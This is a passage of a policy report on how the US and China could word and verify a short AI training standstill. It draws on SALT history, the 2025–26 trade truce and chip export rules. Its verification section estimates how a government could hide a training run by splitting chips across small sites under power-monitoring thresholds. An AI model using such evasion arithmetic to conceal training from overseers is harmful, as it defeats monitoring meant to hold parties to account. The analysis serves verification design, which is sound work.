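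The Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Its second article barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, as the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* records. The parties did not define either word.

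The negotiators had tried to agree on a definition of a heavy missile but failed. *SALT I* (1972) sorts the attached papers into agreed statements, common understandings and unilateral statements. The American delegation put its definition in a unilateral statement, after first expressing regret that the Soviet side would not accept a common one. The United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the Soviet SS-11, the largest light missile then in service.

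The Soviet Union was already developing the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger than the SS-11, and began deploying it in converted SS-11 silos in the mid-1970s. Many Americans called this a violation. The deployment broke the American definition, which the Soviet government had never accepted. In its July 1979 compliance report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing, the State Department did not claim a breach.

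A limit that both sides had accepted also turned out to be ambiguous. They had agreed that modernisation would not increase a silo's dimensions by more than "10–15 percent", but not whether depth, diameter or both could grow by that much. A 15% increase in depth alone raises the volume by 15%. The same increase in diameter alone raises it by 32%, because the area depends on the square of the diameter (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Increasing both raises it by 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The SALT II treaty of 1979 replaced this limit with one of 32% on volume.

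Moscow refused to define a heavy missile because it knew it was about to deploy the SS-19. The wording neither caused the Soviet Union to build that missile nor brought down the agreement. American negotiators could have held out for a definition, but they might have lost the freeze on numbers. Their mistake was to let a unilateral statement look like a safeguard, so the public thought the Soviet Union had cheated when the missile appeared. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) shows that the definition was still on the American list of unresolved issues in November 1975. SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the SS-19. This time both leaders signed the agreed statements and common understandings as well as the treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT II Treaty* notes.

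SALT I also led to a dispute over an alleged violation that the parties resolved. In 1973 American satellites spotted new silos in the Soviet missile fields, which would have broken the ban on additional launchers if they held missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them among the alleged infractions. The Soviets said the silos were control posts. Neither side disputed what the ban covered, so the Americans only had to find out what the silos contained. They kept watching, concluded that the Soviet explanation was true, and closed the matter by 1977.

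Both governments could raise such questions in the Standing Consultative Commission. Its mandate, quoted in a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". An official could therefore ask about a strange silo without accusing anyone of cheating.

### Vague on purpose, or precise

Diplomats often leave words vague deliberately. A vague text can be finished quickly, while the parties still want one, and it lets each leader describe the result at home as a success. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China. There would have been no communiqué if Nixon had insisted on settling how much that verb concedes. Americans and Chinese have disagreed about it ever since, yet their relations have lasted more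 than fifty years.

A vague limit may also lead a careful party to stay well clear of it, while a precise list shows a less careful party what is still allowed. Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado warned that the Paris list covered only gas centrifuges in detail and might leave Iran other routes. The usual remedy is a general phrase followed by examples, which is what the Paris negotiators chose.

The argument for precise wording is that vague terms can hide a disagreement until after signing, when it does more harm. A party that discovers the disagreement before signing can still bargain or walk away. If it finds out later, it has already stopped work, and it may mistake an honest difference in interpretation for cheating and start racing again.

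An agreement can let a party save face and still set clear limits. The Paris Agreement was exact about centrifuges, but the Europeans recognised the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation", so Iran could say it had surrendered no right. The negotiators got much of the political benefit of ambiguity from the wording on status and motive, while keeping the wording on conduct clear.

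### What two studies found

Four cases chosen because people argued about them can't show how often vague wording does harm. Two systematic studies provide better evidence, though neither concerns technology.

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna asked whether the content of a ceasefire affects how long peace lasts. She examined 48 ceasefires between pairs of states in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997, using duration analysis, which estimates how each feature of an agreement changes the risk that fighting resumes. States on good terms may both write better agreements and keep the peace, so Fortna controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how often the two states had fought before.

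Stronger ceasefire agreements still lasted longer. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for handling disputes seemed to help, and more specific agreements also tended to be more durable. The commissions are probably the most useful of these measures for an AI standstill, because they cost little and need no troops. The evidence for specificity is harder to interpret, since detailed agreements usually contain the other measures too. Ceasefire violations are also much easier to notice than training runs.

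Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram studied wording more directly in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016). Negotiators usually save flexible language for the most controversial points, so poor compliance with those points might reflect the controversy rather than the wording. To reduce this problem, Linos and Pegram chose the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding set of standards for national human rights institutions. Officials of such institutions drafted the text, so governments had little chance to water it down. Some safeguards were firm requirements, while others, such as the power to hear individual complaints, were optional.

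They then compared 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, although the document was not binding. In the data, flexible wording worked about as well as leaving a safeguard out, and authoritarian states ignored the flexible terms or even reduced their efforts on them.

This suggests that a "should" like those in the White House Accord may get much less compliance than a "will". But the study measured institutions' formal design, which is easy to copy, and setting up a human rights office gives no rival an advantage. Firm wording may get less compliance when a country could lose its lead by complying. Together with Fortna's, the findings favour precise wording for anything a party needs the other to do. They do not show that a vague agreement is worse than none, because neither study includes cases where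 negotiators failed to reach an agreement.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose two governments are about to announce that "each side will refrain from new frontier training for 90 days." Four officials, all acting in good faith, could each read that sentence differently. The second column uses the developer from earlier in the report, whose 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

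| Honest reading | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| "New" means runs that have not started yet | Finish a run begun the day before, using up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| "New" means any further training, so everything stops | No frontier training at all |
| "Frontier training" means pretraining a next-generation model | Spend the same 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for existing models |
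| "Each side" means the governments and their own laboratories | Carry on as before, because it is a private company |

The clauses below, with a start date of 1 March 2027 as an example, remove all four ambiguities.

| Element | Draft | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "From 1 March to 29 May 2027 (UTC), no public body or company in our territory, or controlled from it, will run any computation that changes the weights of a covered model. A model is covered if its training, counting reinforcement learning and any earlier model it began from, has used or would use more than 10^26 FLOP." | An argument about "new", "frontier" or "each side" |
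| Baseline | "Each of us may keep and use models trained before 1 March. By 22 February we will exchange lists of covered models, released or not, and of runs in progress. Those runs will stop on 1 March at a saved copy." | A surprise model that nobody can date |
| Exclusions | "Developers may alter a covered model to close a security flaw or block misuse, using at most 10^23 FLOP per model in total. We will report each change within seven days. There are no other exclusions." | A last-minute exemption like Iran's 20 centrifuges |
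| Notice | "Either of us may leave early by giving 21 days' written notice and naming the training that will resume." | An ending that only one side has prepared for |
| Complaints | "Either of us may ask about conduct that seems inconsistent with this text, or unclear under it. The other's named contact will answer in writing within five days, and the contacts will meet within another five. A side that is still not satisfied may resume on 48 hours' notice." | A false alarm that ends the standstill, or a real breach that goes unanswered |
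| Record | "These words are our whole understanding. It is a political commitment, not a legal one. We will publish them together and unchanged." | Side promises, unilateral definitions and two different announcements |

The exclusion is deliberately narrow. At the speed assumed above, 10^23 FLOP would take the developer's chips about 42 minutes, which should be enough for a repair but far too little to train a new generation of model. The 10^26 threshold is only an example, and choosing a threshold is a separate problem. The draft still allows a large model to produce training data for a smaller one below the limit, so parties who object would have to add a sentence prohibiting it.

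No draft will anticipate every case, so each side should also test it before signing. Each sends the other a list of five or six things its developers might do during the 90 days and asks for a written yes or no on each. Any such list in Beijing would have included a question about satellites. The list reveals something about the sender's plans, so a wary government may include activities it doesn't intend to carry out. If the other side refuses to answer, as the Soviet delegation in effect did over heavy missiles, the party that asked should assume the activity will happen and decide whether it still wants the deal.

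A word can stay vague if each party could act on its own reading for the whole 90 days without the other calling it a breach. The parties need not agree on why they are stopping, who asked first, whether the danger is rogue AI or unemployment, or whether to call the result a pause. They can usually leave open what each would do after a breach, since each knows the other can resume. They can also settle the terms of a fuller agreement later, provided that the standstill ends on a set date and doesn't depend on progress towards that agreement. North Korea's commitment to hold back "while productive dialogues continue" didn't meet this condition, because either government could decide at any time that the dialogue was no longer productive.

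## A worked case: chips and AI between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have no AI agreement as precise as the 90-day draft above. Their closest equivalent to a standstill involving computing power is the trade truce they began in Geneva in May 2025. The truce mostly concerns tariffs, which the two governments first cut and then froze. But many of the disputes over whether either side had broken it have been about chips or the minerals that chipmakers need.

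### Geneva and the Ascend guidance

On 12 May 2025, after a weekend of talks, the two governments issued a joint statement on trade, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) calls their first in many years. Each side suspended 24 percentage points of its extra tariffs for 90 days and kept 10 points in place. China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States made no promise about export controls in the statement.

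The next day the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS said in its press release that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make the chips without the necessary licence, so anyone who used them would be handling illegal goods. BIS soon reworded the release to warn of risks instead. The guidance itself had been milder than the original release. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS used it to warn companies that using Ascend chips "risks violating" the rules and that they should check their supplier's authorisations first.

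China's commerce ministry said the new wording changed nothing of substance. On 19 May it accused the United States of undermining the Geneva consensus, and two days later it warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. Later that month Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. On 30 May Trump posted that China had "totally violated" its agreement. His officials were complaining about rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China had required export licences for seven of them since April and was granting the licences slowly. Beijing denied any breach and accused the United States of breaches including the Ascend guidance and the software restrictions.

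Neither accusation fits the joint statement well. The United States had promised to lower tariffs and had done so. China's promise covered countermeasures, and it had introduced its licensing rules two days after Trump's April tariffs. But the rules applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that they were not aimed at the United States. Each government seems to have expected the truce to stop the other's hostile measures in general, but neither had put that in the text.

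The Ascend guidance also raised a question that came up again in 2026: whether explaining an old rule counts as adding a new one. BIS could say that the law was the same on 13 May as on 12 May, but the guidance changed a great deal for a foreign company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei.

### London, Busan and two accounts of one deal

After a call between the presidents, negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on a framework for carrying out the Geneva deal. Late that month China's commerce ministry said that it would approve eligible exports of controlled goods and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictions. In early July the makers of chip-design software said they could sell to China again. Technology controls had therefore become part of the truce, but because the framework was unpublished, outsiders learned what Washington had promised mainly by seeing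 which restrictions it lifted. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the Ascend guidance.

In August the United States extended its tariff suspension to 10 November 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs*, 2025). The truce nearly collapsed before then. On 29 September BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls that covered goods made abroad and required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI research with military potential. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff.

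Emergency talks in Malaysia rescued the truce, and on 30 October Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to extend it for a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the *Financial Times* that there was an understanding that, other things being equal, the two countries had reached a balance they could work within for the next 12 months, according to Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*. That condition gives either side an easy way out, since circumstances rarely stay the same for a year. Bessent also expected the two countries to sign the deal within a week, but each government published its own account of it.

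Both governments said they would suspend their newest measures for a year, the United States its Affiliates Rule and China its October controls. Their accounts differed on what else China had conceded. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to end retaliation against American chipmakers. China's commerce ministry said China would suspend the October controls, and said only that the two sides had reached a consensus on handling the cases of individual companies.

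A year later, the Chinese account had proved more accurate about what China did. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that Beijing has suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its system of controls. Anyone relying on an unsigned deal should therefore trust what each party says about its own obligations more than what it claims the other side has promised.

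### Which chip measures the truce suspended

The Busan truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but around Xi's visit to Washington that September, Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027. The truce never covered the main American controls on AI chips. Mondaq noted in May 2025 that BIS had announced no change to the requirement that Chinese companies have licences for advanced chips, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes that requirement as still in force in November 2026.

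Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 November 2026 but kept the blacklist itself in place (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will stay suspended until 27 January. Other parts of the truce, including tariff relief and the pause on additional rare-earth controls, run to 10 January, according to the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

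| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for advanced AI chips going to Chinese companies | In force throughout | The Legal 500 |
| US blacklist (the Entity List) | In force when the truce was renewed in 2025 | Swanson |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 10 November 2026; reports of the extension name tariffs and minerals, not this rule | Swanson; China's commerce ministry also announced the suspension |
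| US limits on chip-design software | Lifted in July 2025 | The software companies |
| US guidance on Ascend chips | Reworded in May 2025, apparently never withdrawn | BIS |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 | Xinhua |
| Chinese licensing of those minerals, and the ban on sales to US military users | In force | VOA |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | The Straits Times |

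For AI, the truce has done little more than hold off a wider American blacklist and Chinese restrictions on minerals. It does not limit the chips a country may install or the models it may train. Washington changed its licences for some Nvidia chips, and Beijing changed its unwritten advice to its companies not to buy them, without amending the truce.

### The two texts of September 2026

The two governments had talked about AI before Xi came to Washington. They held their first official meeting on it in May 2024, and each published its own summary afterward. The American side complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese side about chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced a new dialogue before the White House formally did. Negotiators then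 discussed AI during September's trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At the end of the Washington summit, each government again published its own text. The extracts below come from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which reproduces both. The last row also draws on Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
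|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

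Trump's use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general does no harm while the governments are only talking, because everyone knows what he means. It could do a lot of harm in a standstill, because most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A promise not to train it would cover every new model under Trump's definition, but possibly none under the specialists' definition.

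The difference between "by" and "in" matters even less. Strictly, "by November" might require a meeting before the month began, but a meeting in November would satisfy the Chinese text and most people's reading of the American one. What counts as an exchange is less clear, because neither text specifies the participants or their rank. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. They did discuss AI there on 19 November, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session for officials that month. Neither has complained about the other's compliance. Both kept their word if the presidents' conversation counts as an exchange, but may have missed the date if it doesn't.

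The most serious gap is that neither text defines "incident", a word both use. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notice each side would have to give.

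Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a telephone line between the two governments would work only if each first had a domestic system that made large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be likely to trigger such a call.

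### November: the dialogue and the chip rule

Bessent said in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not offer to slow development or ask China to, and both countries could do everything on his list while training at full speed.

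Six days later BIS released a rule on remote access, the renting of chips in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been able to rent them in third countries. Exporters now need a licence for covered chips if they know that the data centre receiving them will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule counts linked data centres together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier in the report, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 750 chips more than ten years, so the threshold is high enough for ordinary business use but too low for renting a frontier training cluster in one place.

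The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies already rent. Operators already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future exports, and chips installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule would have breached the truce if the truce had been a standstill on computing power.

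BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it a significant policy shift, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations. WilmerHale seems to be right, and the two countries had the same argument over the Ascend guidance. In both cases, Washington presents the measure as a consequence of rules that predate the truce, and Beijing sees it as new.

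China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. The AI passages of the September texts contain no promises about chips. Beijing must therefore have meant either something the presidents said in private or a general expectation that neither side would make matters worse, and outsiders can't tell which.

The rule is harder to dismiss as the work of one hostile agency because BIS announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent, who runs the Treasury, as the lead American official on relations with China. Bessent presumably sees the rule and the dialogue as compatible, since the rule protects the American lead and the dialogue reduces accidents. But together they would suggest to a Chinese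 negotiator that no American promise about AI covers chips unless it explicitly includes them.

### Shenzhen: Bessent's account and Xinhua's

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS expected the rule to take effect. In his television interview the next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in several ways that are not equivalent. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

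Suppose a general orders an attack and sends drones that choose their own targets. This satisfies the last version of the promise, since a human launched the operation, but not the first, since the drones make military decisions without a person. There is no record of which of these promises Xi heard, if any.

The Chinese account doesn't settle whether the two governments agreed to anything new. Xinhua's report, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It does include a line about human control of AI, but Xi had already taken that position in September. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, he asked at the White House that AI development be "always under human control". His November remarks are therefore weak evidence of a new agreement. The Chinese government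 has not publicly contradicted Bessent, perhaps because it has no reason to object to what he said.

Washington had yet to publish its own account of the talks by 20 November, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released afterwards mentioned the military understanding. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

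The best available record of the Shenzhen understanding is one side's television interview. The two governments documented the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons better. Both included it in their published summaries, where a future official in either country can look it up. That promise was narrower, though, and neither side was likely to want to break it.

### Would either side slow down?

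Neither government has offered to slow its AI development. Xi has publicly called for human control and coordination, which a country can claim to provide however fast it develops AI. A Chinese proposal for a shared vocabulary goes further, because it would include terms for when training should be slowed or halted. The September texts contain no such terms.

Agreeing on shared terms would be an easy place to start. Officials could agree that "halt" means saving a model's weights and making no further changes to them, and that "slow" means keeping to a stated amount of computing per month. They could also name test results that would call for one or the other. Neither government would have to stop anything to write such a list, and if they later wanted a standstill in a hurry, they would already have terms for it. Agreeing on terms wouldn't make either government willing to use them, though.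 They would still have to decide who runs the tests, and a country that is behind may suspect that the other side will choose thresholds that only the lagging country is about to cross.

American caution starts with Trump's belief that the United States is ahead in AI. In May he told Fox News that the country led "by a lot" and that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, though he also said he wanted some. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks confidence in this lead gives Trump more leeway to approve talks. That is plausible, but the same confidence also gives him little reason to stop work on AI.

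Bessent argues on security grounds that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a reasonable argument against the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a joint pause, since neither country would then be producing stronger models for attackers.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. He said September's limited results may be nearly all the relationship can support for now. He still favours dialogue to help each government understand the risks.

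Beijing also has reason to be cautious, because Trump has been inconsistent on AI regulation. He told Fox News in November that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported.

### How much weight an unwritten AI standstill could bear

The trade truce has lasted longer than its texts would suggest. By early December 2026 it was almost 19 months old and had survived two near-collapses and, more recently, an open accusation that Washington had violated the leaders' understandings. A week after threatening countermeasures over the chip rule, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Each side still wants a lot from the other and can do it quick, obvious harm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that new Chinese controls on rare earths would destroy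 the truce, which is presumably why China has not imposed them.

Tariffs are also easy to check. Governments publish the rates, and importers learn at the border what they owe. Even so, each break took about a month to repair. The London framework came 28 days after the Ascend guidance, and Busan came 31 days after the Affiliates Rule. A month of lost trade is expensive, but shipments can start again. In the example used throughout this report, a developer with 100,000 chips can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 30 days. If the two governments took as long to resolve a dispute over AI training, the run could be over before they agreed whether it was allowed, and the developer would keep the model.

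Trade restrictions could serve as the penalty that an AI standstill lacks. China could respond to a secret American training run by cutting off gallium, and the United States could respond to a Chinese one with tariffs. But linking the standstill to trade also exposes it to every trade dispute. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. An AI standstill that depended on the same general goodwill would have been in danger that week for reasons unrelated to AI.

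An unwritten understanding between these two governments could probably support a warning call during an incident, or a promise about nuclear weapons that both want to keep anyway. It might support a delay of a few weeks in releasing a named model, because the other side would see the release. It could not be trusted to hold a limit on training for months, because the two sides would probably disagree about what the limit covered and have no agreed way to find out what happened.

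They would also need to write down whether new chip controls count as a breach. Beijing treated them as one in 2025 and again in 2026, while Washington presented them as applications of existing rules. One sentence could settle this. It could say that neither side will tighten its controls on chips or chipmaking minerals before the end date, which the United States would probably refuse, or that export controls are outside the understanding, which China would probably refuse. It would be better to discover that disagreement before announcing the standstill or stopping any training run.

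## Checking whether it is being kept

Each side has to find out what the other is doing, and how hard that is depends mostly on what they have agreed to stop. A public release is the easiest breach to catch. A large new data centre takes months to build, and analysts can follow the work in satellite images long before anyone trains a model there. Training in a known data centre is much harder to catch, because the building looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Only someone with access can detect that training, or a company's internal use of a new model. Research ideas are the hardest to police, because a few people can test many of them on a handful of chips.

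### How much electricity a secret run needs

One way to look for secret training is to monitor electricity use. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 100,000 chips running for 30 days. If each chip draws 1.5 kW, including cooling and networking, the run needs about 150 MW. A cheat can reduce the power draw by using fewer chips for longer.

| Length of the run | Chips | Power |
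|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| Six weeks | 69,000 | 103 MW |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 48 MW |
| One year | 8,000 | 12 MW |

A new 150 MW site would be hard to hide, but a 12 MW site would not stand out, because many other data centres are of similar size or larger and most data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity.

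A cheat can also split the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a government could probably hide a site that small. They expect searching for buildings to work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips, if at all. During a 90-day standstill, a cheat could therefore complete the whole run at seven hidden sites of 5,000 chips each. It would need nine if splitting the work required 30% more computing, which Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could easily afford.

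Short standstills are easier to check, because a cheat that wants to finish a training run within six weeks needs 69,000 chips. But checking gets harder every year. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and the trend in algorithms described earlier cuts the computing needed to about a third. A model that takes 150 MW to train in 30 days now would take about 31 MW to train in the same time a year later.

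Power data is also of little use for monitoring known sites, because a company that switches chips from serving customers to training models may use about as much electricity as before. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, starting from the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones.

### What the parties can do without a treaty

The timings in the table are rough estimates.

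| Method | What it can detect | How fast | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Large purchases and missing chips, but not how anyone uses them | Weeks to months | Low: customers' names and order sizes |
| Satellite images | New buildings, substations and cooling equipment | Months before a site opens | Low: the other side can look anyway |
| Power data | Large undeclared sites | Days to weeks | Moderate: how busy each site is |
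| Intelligence | Almost anything, but unreliably | Unpredictable | High for the side that uses it, which may expose a source |
| Staff who report breaches | Secret runs, internal use, false declarations | Days, if someone speaks up | Moderate: trade secrets may come out too |
| Embedded evaluators | Training and internal use at the host company | Days | High: code, plans and unreleased models |
| Exchanged declarations | Nothing alone, but they can contradict other evidence | On agreed dates | Moderate: lists of sites, models and runs |

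Washington can learn more from chip records than Beijing can, because American companies design most of the best chips and the US government can ask them who bought what. But Washington cannot see Huawei's sales inside China. Records also start late, since millions of AI chips are already in use and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of them.

The SALT agreements made satellites more useful by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. Two governments could easily include both promises in an informal standstill.

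Employees can reveal violations that satellites can't detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report violations 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to people in more danger and their families. Breaking an informal standstill usually isn't a crime, so laws that protect people who report illegal conduct may not cover an employee who reveals a secret training run, and the employee's contract may forbid the disclosure. Companies could reduce the risk by waiving confidentiality for staff who report a suspected breach to a named contact.

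Embedded evaluators are comparable to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time at American nuclear plants since 1978. An evaluator can check a declared run quickly but may never hear about a site the company hides. An American evaluator chosen by an American company would also do little to reassure Beijing. Scher's list includes a cheaper option, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. Scher concedes that this would not stop a competent cheat.

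Scher and colleagues illustrate, without recommending, a path to their agreement in which the United States and China exchange confidential declarations every year about high-consequence AI systems and the location and capacity of data centres. The two countries also give advance notice of large training runs. Yearly declarations would be too slow for a 90-day standstill, which needs them before it starts and perhaps every two weeks after that. A cheat can lie in a declaration, but if satellites later find an undeclared site, the false declaration is useful evidence because the site's owner can't claim that nobody asked about it.

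### Checking a data centre from inside

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could verify many AI agreements soon, but only with strong political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. Most of the technical methods they studied need years of development. Chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. A tamper-proof device that sits beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Until then, inspectors with physical access can often make up for the missing technology, since they can count chips and install cameras immediately.

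A company could show that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run by accounting for their time. It would keep a register of every job, let inspectors rerun a sample in a data centre both sides trust, and show that the unaccounted hours are too few for a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the company has to account for at least 68% of the total. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for 99.7%, which requires much more complete records. Nobody has yet built a data centre that both Washington and Beijing would trust to rerun the jobs.

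Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for joining a large training run efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody reconnected the groups.

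### Research ideas

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research. Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.5 kW each, eight chips draw 12 kW, a thousandth of the power of the year-long training run above and little more than a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

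Whistleblowers and intelligence would probably work best against secret projects. For known laboratories, Scher favours automated checks of code and of what people ask AI models to do. Researchers need to test many ideas at a larger scale before they can trust them, so inspectors could review big training runs for unfamiliar methods. This would make the results of secret research harder to use, though it would not uncover the research itself.

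These methods work better while people do the research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch. If AI takes over most of the research, a secret project will need chips but very few employees who could expose it.

Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut research to 1–10% of its previous level. An informal standstill would cut it much less because it makes nothing illegal. Negotiators of a short standstill should probably leave small-scale research out of the agreement rather than include a promise that nobody can check.

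Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want an international halt. Their doubts about detecting small sites are more persuasive because those doubts weaken the case for such a halt.

### When monitoring reveals too much

Countries often refuse arms inspections because inspectors would learn things that could help the other side in a war or an arms race, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Allowing inspections could remove the other side's fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare.

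In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country can arm secretly while another watches. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − c.**

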